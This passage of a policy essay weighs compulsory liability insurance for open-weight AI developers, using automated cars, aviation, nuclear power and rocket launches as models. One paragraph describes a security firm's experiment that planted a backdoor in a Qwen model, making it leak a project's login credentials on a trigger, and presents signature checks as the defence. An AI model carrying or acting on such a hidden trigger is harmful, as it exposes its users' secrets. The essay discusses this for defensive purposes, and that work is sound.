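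The evidence that insurance weakened care is suggestive, and although the size of the effect is uncertain, it should worry anyone designing a rule for AI. Insurance may have made drivers less careful even though they risk their own lives in a crash. A developer faces no such danger, so full coverage from an insurer that doesn't check its work could do more harm. The Texas oil bonds, whose issuers could refuse bad operators, seem to have made operators more careful.

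### Self-driving cars

A car that drives itself weakens the case for making the user responsible, because the person inside may have done nothing wrong. Under ordinary fault rules, a victim would have to sue the manufacturer and prove that the software was defective. Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* avoids this by keeping the duty to insure on the user and making the insurer pay first. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to anyone hurt, including the person in the driving seat, without proof of fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever else was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

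The Act also lets an insurer refuse to pay a policyholder who was hurt because they made a forbidden change to the car's software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay anyone else hurt in the accident, but it can recover the money from the policyholder. Similarly, a business that stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model could have to repay its insurer for the compensation paid to victims.

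An insurer can recover from the manufacturer only if the manufacturer is already liable to the victim under some other law. If the courts held that developers owe nothing for misuse, an insurer that paid for harm by an open-weight model would therefore recover nothing. The insurer also needs evidence of what went wrong. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that the Act has no rules on recording a vehicle's data or on who may see it, whereas Germany requires a recorder that shows whether the person or the system was driving.

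According to Goudkamp, a legal scholar, the arrangement has been in force in Great Britain since April 2021 but remains largely untested because self-driving cars are still so rare there. Its main attraction for AI is that the insurer, instead of the victims, would have to bring the difficult lawsuit. Thousands of victims of a cyberattack might each struggle to prove which model the attacker had used, but an insurer that had already paid them would have a large sum to recover and the money to hire experts.

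### Airlines

Article 50 of the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on airlines' liability for passengers, baggage and cargo, requires countries to make their airlines carry "adequate insurance". It doesn't specify an amount, but it lets a country demand proof of adequate insurance from foreign airlines that fly in. South Africa reproduces the article in a schedule to its *Carriage by Air Act, 1946*.

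The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) sets minimum amounts of aviation insurance. Airlines must insure their flights. For other aircraft, the duty falls on whoever has continuing control of their use, presumed to be the registered owner unless the owner proves otherwise. The duty also covers leased aircraft. The minimum cover for people and property on the ground depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight and is set in special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40.

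| Maximum take-off weight | Minimum cover per accident, in special drawing rights |
|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 0.75 million |
| 1 to 2.7 tonnes | 3 million |
| 12 to 25 tonnes | 80 million |
| 50 to 200 tonnes | 300 million |
| 500 tonnes or more | 700 million |

A Boeing 737, at about 79 tonnes, needs cover of a little over $400 million, about 20 times the US minimum. Weight is easy to check, because it appears on the aircraft's safety certificate, and it is a reasonable guide to the damage a crash could do. An AI model's computing power is just as easy to check, but it is a much worse guide to how dangerous the model is.

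The regulation also requires cover for war, terrorism, hijacking and sabotage, which insurers withdrew for a time after the attacks of September 2001. The regulation is therefore a precedent for making a company insure against a crime that a stranger commits with its machine, though other laws determine the company's liability. An airline can also guard against hijackers on the day of the flight by screening passengers and locking the cockpit, whereas a developer can't stop a criminal who has already downloaded its model's weights.

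Authorities enforce aviation insurance requirements by controlling permission to fly. Airlines must file proof of insurance with the authorities, which must stop a plane from taking off if they aren't satisfied with its cover. They can also withdraw an EU airline's operating licence or refuse landing rights to a foreign one. In the United States, airlines must keep their proof of cover open to public inspection, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. These controls work because large planes need airports and airlines need a licence anyway.

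### Businesses that run open-weight models

Cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are the closest equivalent to airlines. There are relatively few of them, regulators can find them, and they can see how customers use the models. Lawmakers could require them and other deployers (businesses that run a model for themselves or their customers) to insure any model above the capability threshold.

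Their insurers could require the controls recommended in the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance described by Help Net Security: filtering what users ask, checking the model's answers, restricting access, limiting how many requests a user can make and keeping people in charge of important decisions. An insurer could check from the company's records that these controls were running and charge more after a string of minor incidents. A cloud company can also count its requests, so its required cover could rise with its activity.

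Insurers could also ask where the model came from. In one experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a Qwen model. When run as a coding assistant, the model leaked a project's login credentials in response to a particular trigger. The guidance therefore advises businesses to check a cryptographic signature showing that the file is the one the developer published. This check would reduce the risk and help settle claims. If the signature matched, the deployer's insurer might have a case against the developer. If it didn't, the developer could reasonably say that the harmful model was someone else's work.

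Requiring deployers to insure also works better when the developer is foreign, because an American business then needs cover whichever model it runs. Insurers might charge more to cover a Chinese model, because they would have little chance of recovering money from the developer. Chinese developers that wanted American customers could then gain by buying insurance or placing assets in the United States.

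Some businesses that could do little harm would still bear the cost. A hospital that uses a capable model to summarise notes on its own servers poses much less danger than a public service that anyone can pay to use. The EU's aviation rules exempt the smallest non-commercial aircraft from war and terrorism cover, and an AI rule could similarly require less cover from deployers that keep the model inside their own organisation.

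### Private copies and uninsured drivers

A criminal who wants help with an attack will probably avoid a monitored service and run the model at home. Neither he nor an ordinary hobbyist has any reason to buy insurance, and users have no equivalent of a number plate that would show they are uninsured. The worst misuse of open weights would therefore resemble an accident caused by an uninsured or hit-and-run driver.

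In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers. Insurers set it up in 1946 under an agreement with the government. Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute, so insured drivers ultimately pay through their premiums. In the United States, North Dakota created a state fund for unpaid judgments in 1947. Many American drivers now have uninsured-motorist cover in their own policies, which pays them if the driver at fault has no insurance.

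A fund for AI could pay victims who can show that a published model contributed to their losses but cannot identify which one. Compulsory insurance alone would pay these victims nothing.

Financing the fund would be much harder than for cars. Uninsured drivers are a minority, about 13% in Cohen and Dehejia's data, and each accident is small compared with the premiums everyone else pays. With open weights, uninsured users might cause most of the serious harm. If developers published ten covered models a year and paid $5 million into the fund for each, the fund would need 40 years to collect enough for one $2 billion disaster. If the disaster came sooner, the fund would have to borrow or rely on the government.

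A flat levy would also make careful developers subsidize careless ones. The levy should be higher for more dangerous models and lower for developers that take proven precautions, so someone still has to judge each model before release.

### Comparing three rules

Lawmakers could make the developer insure, make deployers insure, or make deployers' insurers pay first and then recover money from the developer. In the worked example, a $5 million precaution cuts the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.25%. The example shows how each rule affects the people who could prevent the disaster.

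Suppose one in five disasters would start with a model run by an insured deployer and the other four with a private copy. Deployers could together halve the risk from their own services by spending $400,000 on controls. Suppose also that victims can trace the harm, whoever must insure is strictly liable, and insurers can verify precautions and charge fair premiums.

| Rule | Does the developer take its precaution? | Do deployers add controls? | Who pays when a private copy causes the disaster? |
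|---|---|---|---|
| Developer insures everything | Yes, it saves $15 million | No, they save nothing | The developer's insurer |
| Deployers insure | No, it saves nothing | Yes, they save $2 million | Nobody |
| Deployers insure first and can recover from an uninsured developer | No, it saves $0.15 million at most | Yes, they save about $1.9 million | Nobody |
| Deployers insure first, and the developer insures against their claims and harm from private copies | Yes, it saves $13.5 million | Yes, they save $1 million | The developer's insurer |

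Requiring only deployers to insure is the worst option in this example, because it gives the developer, which can make the model safer before publication, no financial reason to do so. Customers who pay for a model might prefer a safer one if it lowered their premiums, but a developer that gives its model away would earn nothing from that preference. A right to recover from the developer adds little, because a start-up with $100 million could repay only a twentieth of a $2 billion claim.

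Requiring the developer to insure only against deployers' claims would not be enough either. The developer would save at most $3 million by taking the $5 million precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if at least a third of the disasters began with insured deployers. Nobody knows the share, but it may well be lower for deliberate attacks, since attackers have good reason to avoid monitored services.

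The last rule in the table lets a deployer's insurer recover from the developer's insurer, and the figures assume that it can do so only if the deployer kept its controls running. This condition gives both sides a reason to take care. If the deployer's insurer could always recover everything, the deployer would save nothing by adding controls. However, the insurers would argue about whether the controls were running, and both would have to set money aside for the same disaster. Trout's proposal to make one party solely liable would avoid that waste.

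The choice therefore depends on the developer's wealth. If Meta publishes a model, the law need not require it to buy insurance, provided Meta is liable for harm from private copies and for the losses of deployers' insurers. Those insurers can pay first and then recover from Meta. For a start-up, the duty to insure has to begin with the developer, because most of the danger in the example comes from copies that no other insurer would cover. Requiring deployers to insure as well would be worth the extra cost mainly for the largest public services, where monitoring can prevent the most harm.

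## Setting the amount: nuclear power and space launch

A start-up that must insure before publishing a model needs to know how much cover to buy. If the law requires too little, victims of a disaster will not be fully compensated, and the premium may be too small to make precautions worthwhile, as in the worked example below about $567 million of cover. If it requires more than any insurer will sell, it effectively bans the release. US nuclear power law bases the amount on what insurers will sell and makes the whole industry contribute more after an accident, while US space launch law bases it on the damage a particular rocket could do.

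### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors and to ensure that money would be available to the public after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, gives the amounts as of July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owner of each plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance for the site, regardless of how many reactors it has. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments, called retrospective premiums, are due only after an accident.

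| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5%, if a court finds that claims may exceed the rest | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | No set amount |

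The $16.3 billion is also the limit of the industry's liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress has procedures for approving more but has not specified where the money would come from. In return for the limit, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The insurance also protects anyone else who is liable, such as the reactor's designer. Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959) gives the example of someone whose aeroplane crashes into a reactor. All the claims therefore draw on the same money.

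Victims of a nuclear accident might wait years for compensation, because an owner never has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year. The scheme could therefore collect about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to raise the full $15 billion. No accident has yet required these payments. The largest claims so far came from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million of primary cover then available.

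The Act requires much less insurance for reactors below 100 megawatts, between $4.5 million and $74 million depending on their capacity and how many people live nearby. Their owners owe no retrospective premiums, and the government covers claims above the insurance up to a total of $560 million. NuScale, which designs small reactors, plans plants with up to six units of 77 megawatts each. A single policy of at most $74 million would cover all six units, or 462 megawatts, while one reactor of 100 megawatts would need $500 million. An AI law with a sharp capability threshold could likewise require much less insurance from developers that published several specialised models, each just below the threshold.

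The law also has to specify whether the required amount applies to each incident or to all incidents combined. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that insures reactors, describes the $500 million as a single limit for the lifetime of a site. Several criminals could use the same published model in different years, and under a lifetime limit the first victims' claims might use up the money. An AI law that required $2 billion per model would therefore protect people much less than one that required $2 billion per incident, though insurers would charge more for per-incident cover.

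### How insurers came to cover reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies to build reactors in the United States. Companies soon began asking insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. A $5 million policy was large at the time, and Butler guessed that the world's insurers together would have covered no more than $20 million for a single risk.

Nobody knew how much a nuclear accident would cost. In 1957 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the meltdown of a large reactor might kill anywhere from zero to 3,400 people and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the chance of a serious accident in a given year, while others gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

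The Atomic Energy Commission appointed leading insurers to study the problem. After visiting government installations, they concluded that they would have to pool their money. One pool asked every shareholder-owned company selling this kind of liability insurance in the United States for at least $25,000 per reactor. By 1959 it had 141 members. A second pool, of 105 mutual insurers (companies owned by their policyholders), brought the total to $60 million, three times Butler's figure for the old market.

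Earlier American pools had lost money because members kept the good risks and passed the bad ones to the pool. The nuclear pools therefore required members to write all their reactor liability cover through the pool. Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies, including home insurance, so that one accident could not lead to claims under both kinds of policy. This reassured reinsurers, who supplied about 30% of the pools' capacity. Both rules would suit AI, since a single cyberattack could lead to claims under thousands of ordinary business policies as well as the developer's own.

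Trout says that government had to "strong-arm" insurers into offering this cover. Butler's dates suggest less pressure. The pools formed in the spring of 1956, more than a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, and insurers were free to decline. But the government helped a great deal. It shared what it knew about reactors, and the Act then promised up to $500 million of public money above the insurance and ended liability at that point. Congress did not derive the $500 million from the Brookhaven estimates, which ran as high as 14 times that amount. It required the largest reactors to carry as much insurance as private companies would sell, and it still does. From 1975 it replaced the public money for those reactors with the payments from other reactor owners.

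Insurers did not become much more generous with experience. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) reports that the limit on private cover had reached $74 million by 1966, and that the pools were struggling to find more because the world's reinsurers had less to offer. After nearly 70 years with no claim close to the limit, insurers now offer each site $500 million, which is less in real terms than the $60 million they offered in 1957 (about $700 million at current prices). The shared payments have reduced the pressure on insurers to offer more, so this is not a pure test of the market, but it is still a reason to doubt that a small AI requirement would grow by itself as insurers gained experience.

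### How the insurers inspect and rate plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the pools' successor, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. According to Trout, it uses these inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each plant, which raises or lowers the premium. It also sends plant owners its reports and recommendations. Because it has no competitors for this cover, it can pay to make a customer safer without the risk of then losing that customer to a rival.

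The insurers who covered damage to the plants themselves had a stronger tool. McClure describes a clause that let them suspend a policy immediately if an inspector found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service. That works when the policyholder loses the protection, but suspending a policy meant for victims would take the protection away from them instead.

Premiums alone probably do little to make owners careful. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even a discount of a third would save less than $400,000 a year. Pressure from other owners may matter more. The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures the plants and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. Trout cites a case in which a company ignored the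 institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the industry's safety record, because the NRC also inspects plants and can close them, and an owner whose reactor melts down loses an asset worth billions of dollars. AI developers lack that last incentive, since they would still have their model after it caused a disaster. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required reactor owners to carry property insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the site, now at least $1.06 billion.

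### The argument that the cap is a subsidy

Critics say that the liability limit spares nuclear companies the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because the shared payments would apply to each of the three reactors.

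Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked that calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Much depends on the assumed chance of a severe accident. If an accident cost $100 billion, about $84 billion of that would be above the limit. A fair annual premium for that part would be $840,000 per reactor if the chance of an accident were one in 100,000 a year, $8.4 million if it were one in 10,000, and $84,000 if it were one in a million.

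Supporters reply that the limit also benefits the public. A victim who had to sue a single power company might wait longer and recover less, whereas the Act guarantees primary insurance and commits the rest of the industry to pay. The NRC's *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) recommended that Congress make only modest changes, on the ground that the Act allows prompt and fair settlement of claims. The response to Three Mile Island gives this view some support. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, but the total was well within the primary insurance, so the accident did not test the industry's commitment to pay.

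The shared payments are easier to criticise because the money is not available until owners pay it. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that deferred premiums create only an illusion of coverage, and that power companies should build up their own compensation fund if insurers would not sell enough cover. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666*, from a later debate on renewing the Act, records similar doubts about whether companies could pay the premiums when they fell due.

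NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, goes further and calls the industry uninsurable without the Act. It quotes testimony in which American Nuclear Insurers named "catastrophic loss potential" as an obstacle the Act had helped it overcome. This is good evidence about the largest losses, but it does not show that insurers would have sold no coverage without the Act, since the pools wrote their first policy six months before it became law.

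Congress intended the Price-Anderson Act's limit on nuclear liability as temporary help for a young industry, but has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2065. A liability limit for AI developers might be equally hard to remove, in which case the initial figure would matter for a long time.

### Maximum probable loss for a rocket launch

Since 1988, US companies that launch rockets have had to insure against claims from the public and damage to government property, up to an amount called the maximum probable loss. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets this amount for each licence, as *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains. It is the largest loss the FAA can reasonably expect. Federal regulations leave out losses with a probability below one in ten million for harm to the public, and below one in 100,000 for damage to government property.

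To calculate the amount of insurance, the FAA looks at the rocket's size, fuel, payload and path. It works out where debris, an explosion or toxic fumes could reach people or buildings, estimates how many people they might hurt and converts the result into dollars. From 1988, and for decades afterward, it counted each casualty as $3 million. A company can reduce the amount by choosing a route over the ocean, so companies have a reason to take precautions that make an accident less damaging.

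A launch company never has to buy more than $500 million of cover for claims by the public or $100 million for damage to government property, and it can buy less if the world market does not offer that much at a reasonable cost. The FAA has not defined "reasonable cost" precisely, but it refers to NASA's practice of comparing the price of the insurance with the cost of the launch.

If claims from the public exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1988 prices, which is roughly $4 billion today. Congress must first approve the money, and it does not appear to have had to do so yet. The launch company is liable for everything above that until its own money runs out, whereas a reactor owner's liability is capped at $16.3 billion.

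### Sharing the cost among AI developers

Suppose eight developers publish models above the capability threshold, and the law copies the nuclear rule by making each of them owe $150 million after a disaster. Their total would be $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of the $15 billion from reactor owners. Matching that sum would take 100 developers, or about $1.9 billion from each of the eight. Adding a $500 million insurance policy would bring the total to $1.7 billion, which is not enough for the $2 billion disaster in the worked example.

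Actual receipts would probably be smaller. A start-up with $100 million can't pay $150 million. If four of the eight companies were foreign and beyond the reach of US courts, the other four would owe $600 million in total. Under the nuclear rule's annual limit of about $25 million each, they would take six years to pay it.

Reactor owners have a strong reason to pay because they need their licences to run plants worth billions of dollars. The NRC can also keep them in the scheme after their reactors stop operating, and its count of 95 reactors includes a closed one at San Onofre in California. An AI developer has no licence to lose, and it can publish one model and then close down.

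Just as important, a reactor stays in one place, so inspectors can visit it, insurers can count the people who live nearby and the NRC can order its owner to shut it down. None of this is possible with the copies of a published model. Shared payments work for reactors partly because each owner can hope to prevent the accidents it would have to help pay for, even at other owners' plants, whereas developers cannot inspect or correct the copies of a model after its release.

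Developers could still put pressure on each other before a release. But a company that shared the cost of a competitor's disaster would want a say in whether that competitor could release a model, and it might object for commercial reasons. Developers of closed models would be the worst judges, since they gain customers when open models disappear.

Equal payments also ignore what each developer can afford. Nvidia takes in $15 billion in about two weeks, so payments in proportion to revenue could raise as much as the reactor owners owe. But Nvidia would then guarantee models it did not control, and it could avoid the cost by no longer publishing its own. A fund that developers paid into before each release, as Reitze and Rowe wanted for nuclear power, would at least hold real money, but it would grow very slowly with so few contributors.

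### Calculating a maximum probable loss for a model

A rocket carries a known amount of fuel along a planned path for a limited time, whereas a model can be misused for as long as copies exist. The damage it could do depends on how many people try to misuse it, how skilled they are, which tools they connect to it and how well others defend themselves. Tests before release can show whether a model helps someone carry out an attack, but they are much less useful for estimating how often people will try or how much each successful attack will cost.

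The amount would depend largely on the cut-off probability. Suppose a regulator believes that a release has a 1% chance of a $2 billion disaster, a one in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster and a one in ten million chance of a $16 trillion pandemic like COVID-19. If the regulator ignores anything less likely than one in 1,000, the maximum probable loss is $2 billion. If it ignores anything less likely than one in 100,000, the loss is $100 billion. The FAA's cut-off for harm to the public gives $16 trillion. These probabilities are invented, and a regulator's would be little better, because there have been no such disasters to learn from. The Brookhaven experts' estimates of the chance of a reactor disaster differed by a factor of 10,000, even though they understood the physics.

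A ceiling like the FAA's would make the calculation almost irrelevant, because all three answers are above $500 million and the developer would have to buy $500 million of cover each time. That is just below the amount at which the start-up in the worked example takes the precaution. The test of reasonable cost would also require the least cover for models that are cheap to produce, even if they are dangerous. A developer can cheaply distil a small model from a stronger one, and almost any premium would look unreasonable compared with the cost of making the small model.

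The method would work better for comparing releases than for estimating harm. A regulator could set a few fixed amounts, as European aviation law does by aircraft weight, and assign each model to one based on what it can do. A model that could help an amateur attack a power grid would need more cover than one that could only help write convincing scams. The amounts would be political judgments, but developers could plan for them. A developer that removed a dangerous ability before release could move to a lower amount. A precaution that made misuse rarer but no less harmful would not change the required amount, though it could lower the premium.

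### How much cover to require for AI

Trout's preferred mandate would require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. His conversations with insurers suggest that this is far more than they would offer voluntarily. He thinks a few large insurers might sell the cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, if the law required no more than a few hundred million dollars. He expects the market to fail if the requirement is much above $500 million.

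At those prices, $500 million of cover would cost the start-up $30 million to $50 million, up to half of what it owns. A reactor owner pays about $1.1 million for the same limit. If insurers cut the price in proportion when a developer took the $5 million precaution, then at these high prices about $100 million of cover would be enough to get the start-up to take it. But insurers tend to quote such prices because they can't judge the risk, which also makes them unlikely to offer the discount.

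Trout suggests that the government create a supply of $2 billion policies by encouraging developers to form a mutual or requiring insurers to join a pool. Without that action, his $2 billion requirement would stop nearly every covered release, and he calls a halt caused by a lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". A law could avoid this by requiring perhaps $300 million at first and setting dates for increases up to $2 billion, which a regulator could postpone if insurers could not keep up. The early amount would leave victims badly short after a large disaster. The nuclear pools' record suggests that the increases may never come unless lawmakers fix the dates in advance.

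He also wants a limit on liability, mostly for reasons drawn from nuclear power. Companies can't pay more than they own, so a limit set well above what developers could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, takes nothing away from victims. He argues that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive, and suggests that a limit much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

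Capping a developer's liability does less to lower premiums than it may seem, because an insurer's exposure already ends at the policy limit. If the law requires $2 billion of cover, the insurer pays at most $2 billion in damages, whether or not the developer's own liability is capped at that amount. Making one party solely liable helps insurers, but a cap mainly protects the developer. It changes little for a start-up, because bankruptcy already limits what the company can lose.

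Lawmakers could do real harm if they copied the nuclear scheme and limited a rich developer's liability to the available insurance. With a $500 million limit, the $5 million precaution would save Meta only $3.75 million, so Meta would have no financial reason to take it. Without the limit, it would save $15 million. Trout's much higher figure avoids this problem, but his remark about activity is less reassuring for open weights than for reactors. If a developer would release a model only because someone else would bear the cost of a disaster above $200 billion, it may be right to discourage the release.

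Some rich companies might stop publishing model weights if their liability had no limit, though the capability threshold would exempt most harmless models. Lawmakers who still wanted a limit could follow the space launch rule instead of the nuclear one and make the developer liable again for losses above the amount the government agreed to pay.

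## Pricing a risk the developer cannot control after release

An insurer has to price whatever amount of cover a law requires. The worked example assumed that the insurer knew the odds of a disaster and charged a fair premium, equal to the expected loss. Real insurers charge more than the expected loss. For a published model, they would also have to estimate the odds of a kind of disaster that has never happened, involving a product that its maker can't monitor, repair or withdraw.

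### What makes a risk insurable

Trout lists several conditions that insurers look for, taken from an introduction to the industry written for US regulators. Insurers want many similar risks that are independent of one another, and losses that happen by accident. They need to know when and where each loss happened, what caused it and how much it cost. They must also be able to calculate the odds of a loss and charge a premium their customers can afford. House fires come close to meeting all these conditions. An insurer with 100,000 houses in different towns knows roughly how many will burn each year, and a fire in one town doesn't start a fire in another.

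An open-weight release above the capability threshold does badly on nearly every condition for insurability. There might be only ten such releases a year. Attackers would cause much of the harm on purpose, even if the developer did not intend it. Victims may never learn which model an attacker used, and nobody has the data to calculate the odds of harm. A start-up may also be unable to afford the premium.

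Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out a longer test with nine criteria in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' think tank, applied it to generative AI and found the worst problems in the maximum possible loss, the average size of a loss and how much less the insurer knows than its customer. Allen shows how widely the losses vary. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Losses like these are common enough that insurers will eventually learn what a typical one costs, but they can't expect to learn that about catastrophes.

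Insurers can still cover a risk that fails such tests. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss, though not the victims' losses. Insurers cover fewer than a hundred American nuclear reactors, so they do not always require a large number of similar risks. Trout points out that insurability is a subjective judgment and depends heavily on how much risk insurers are willing to take.

### From expected loss to premium

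A premium has four parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + charge for uncertainty

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. Expenses include brokers' commissions and the costs of assessing the customer and handling claims. The cost of capital arises because an insurer must hold enough money to pay claims in a bad year. The investors who supply that money could lose it, so they expect a higher return than safe investments pay. The charge for uncertainty protects the insurer in case its estimate of the odds is wrong.

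Suppose the law requires $300 million of cover, and a disaster would use up the whole limit. If the chance of that is between 0.01% and 1% a year, the expected annual loss is between $30,000 and $3 million. Trout reports premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, which would be $18 million to $30 million a year. Even the lowest of these premiums is six times the highest expected loss. A typical cyber policy costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same cover.

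The cost of capital could explain much of this gap. The table assumes that expenses take 15% of the premium and that investors want 6 percentage points a year more than safe investments pay. It includes no charge for uncertainty. In the third column, the insurer holds the full $300 million for this one policy. In the last column, the policy is one of 100 similar, independent policies, and the insurer holds enough to pay every claim in all but one year in 200, which is the standard in EU insurance law.

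| Chance of a full loss in a year | Expected loss | Premium if the insurer holds the full limit | Premium if it is one of 100 independent policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $30,000 | $19.8 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.1% | $300,000 | $20.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 1% | $3 million | $23.1 million | $4.1 million |

Every premium in the third column is within the range Trout reports, although the odds differ by a factor of 100. An insurer could therefore quote $20 million for a model it thought almost harmless. Such a premium also gives the developer little reason to be careful. The $5 million precaution, which cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.25%, would lower the premium by only about $2.5 million, because the insurer must still be able to pay $300 million and its cost of capital stays almost the same.

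A large insurer wouldn't hold capital equal to the full limit of one policy, because it also insures houses and ships, which are unlikely to produce huge losses in the same year as an AI disaster. It can pass part of the risk to reinsurers as well. Its cost of capital would fall somewhere between the two columns, and the charge for uncertainty would probably make up much of the rest.

The premium for this risk can be high because pessimistic estimates dominate an average. If half of an insurer's experts put the odds of a loss at 0.01% and half at 1%, the average is about 0.5%, and it would still be 0.5% if the optimists put the odds at zero. For a $300 million loss, if one expert in ten puts the odds at 10%, that estimate alone adds $3 million to the expected loss. Insurers also know that whoever offers the lowest price for an unfamiliar risk has probably underestimated it the most, which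 gives them another reason to charge more.

Trout says insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. If a quote of $18 million to $30 million followed that pattern, the insurer would expect a full loss from each developer about once every 17 to 42 years. More likely, insurers can't estimate the odds and are asking for a price that would be safe under almost any estimate.

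### Insuring without control

Lack of control doesn't by itself prevent an insurer from setting a price. Insurers sell cover against hurricane damage even though nobody can control hurricanes. They use physical simulations to estimate how often storms will come and how much damage they will do to the buildings in their path. The homeowner controls only things like the strength of the roof, which the insurer can inspect before it sets the premium.

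Like a house builder, the developer of an open-weight model finishes its work before the danger begins. But insurers of other products also rely on what they can learn and do during the policy, and they lose most of those options once a model's weights are published.

Insurers lose usage data when a developer releases a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can show its insurer how many requests it received, how many it blocked and which accounts it banned. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. The insurer of an open-weight model can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

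An insurer can charge a closed developer more during the policy as its service grows or attracts riskier customers, and the developer can respond by restricting access. An open-weight developer can't reduce the use of copies it doesn't run, so a higher premium would bring in more money for the insurer without making a disaster any less likely.

Threatening to cancel the policy also becomes much less effective after release, because copies of the model stay in use whether or not the policy continues. The threat can still influence a developer, but only one that wants to publish another model.

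An insurer usually benefits when its customer fixes a fault partway through the year. Suppose a closed developer fixes a flaw after three months, cutting the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.25%. The expected loss for the year on $300 million of cover falls from $3 million to about $1.3 million. An open-weight developer can also publish a corrected version, but a criminal has no reason to install it.

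### The incentive at the moment of release

Publication also removes the insurer's usual worry about moral hazard, which mostly concerns what policyholders do once they have cover, such as driving faster or postponing repairs. An open-weight developer chooses its training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish before the main risk begins, so the insurer can set the premium after most of the work is done. A closed developer, by contrast, could buy cover and then cut its spending on monitoring users.

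The developer's lack of control after release reduces moral hazard, but some remains. A developer can still publish tools that make the model more useful to attackers, release a more capable version, or delay a warning about a flaw. The policy could treat each new version as a new release, but a condition on how quickly to warn people would be harder to write. The developer may also know things about the model that it hasn't told the insurer and that an inspection before release might miss.

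If nearly all of the incentive falls on the decision to publish, it matters when the developer pays. Suppose attackers could use a model for five years, and the premium is $4.1 million a year. A developer that has to pay only the first year's premium before publishing faces just a fifth of the total cost while it can still decide not to publish. A start-up that expects to be out of business within a year would ignore the other four premiums.

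### Estimating odds without a record

The Actuary's *Insights* describes losses from generative AI as hard to predict and says there is little historical data. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that their answers mostly reflected opinions, according to Allen.

A few years without a disaster would not help insurers much in pricing the risk. Suppose developers publish ten covered models a year and no disaster happens for ten years. Insurers would have about 500 model-years of experience, so they could be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster was below about 0.6% per model each year, but they couldn't tell whether it was 0.1% or 0.01%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 disaster-free model-years. These figures also assume that the models are all equally dangerous, but a model published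 in the tenth year would probably be far more capable than one from the first.

Trout calls the complaint about missing data distracting, because every new risk lacks a loss history. He also argues that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was, since testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses. Tests do provide information that nuclear insurers never had, but neither tests nor a maximum probable loss can show how many people will try to misuse the model.

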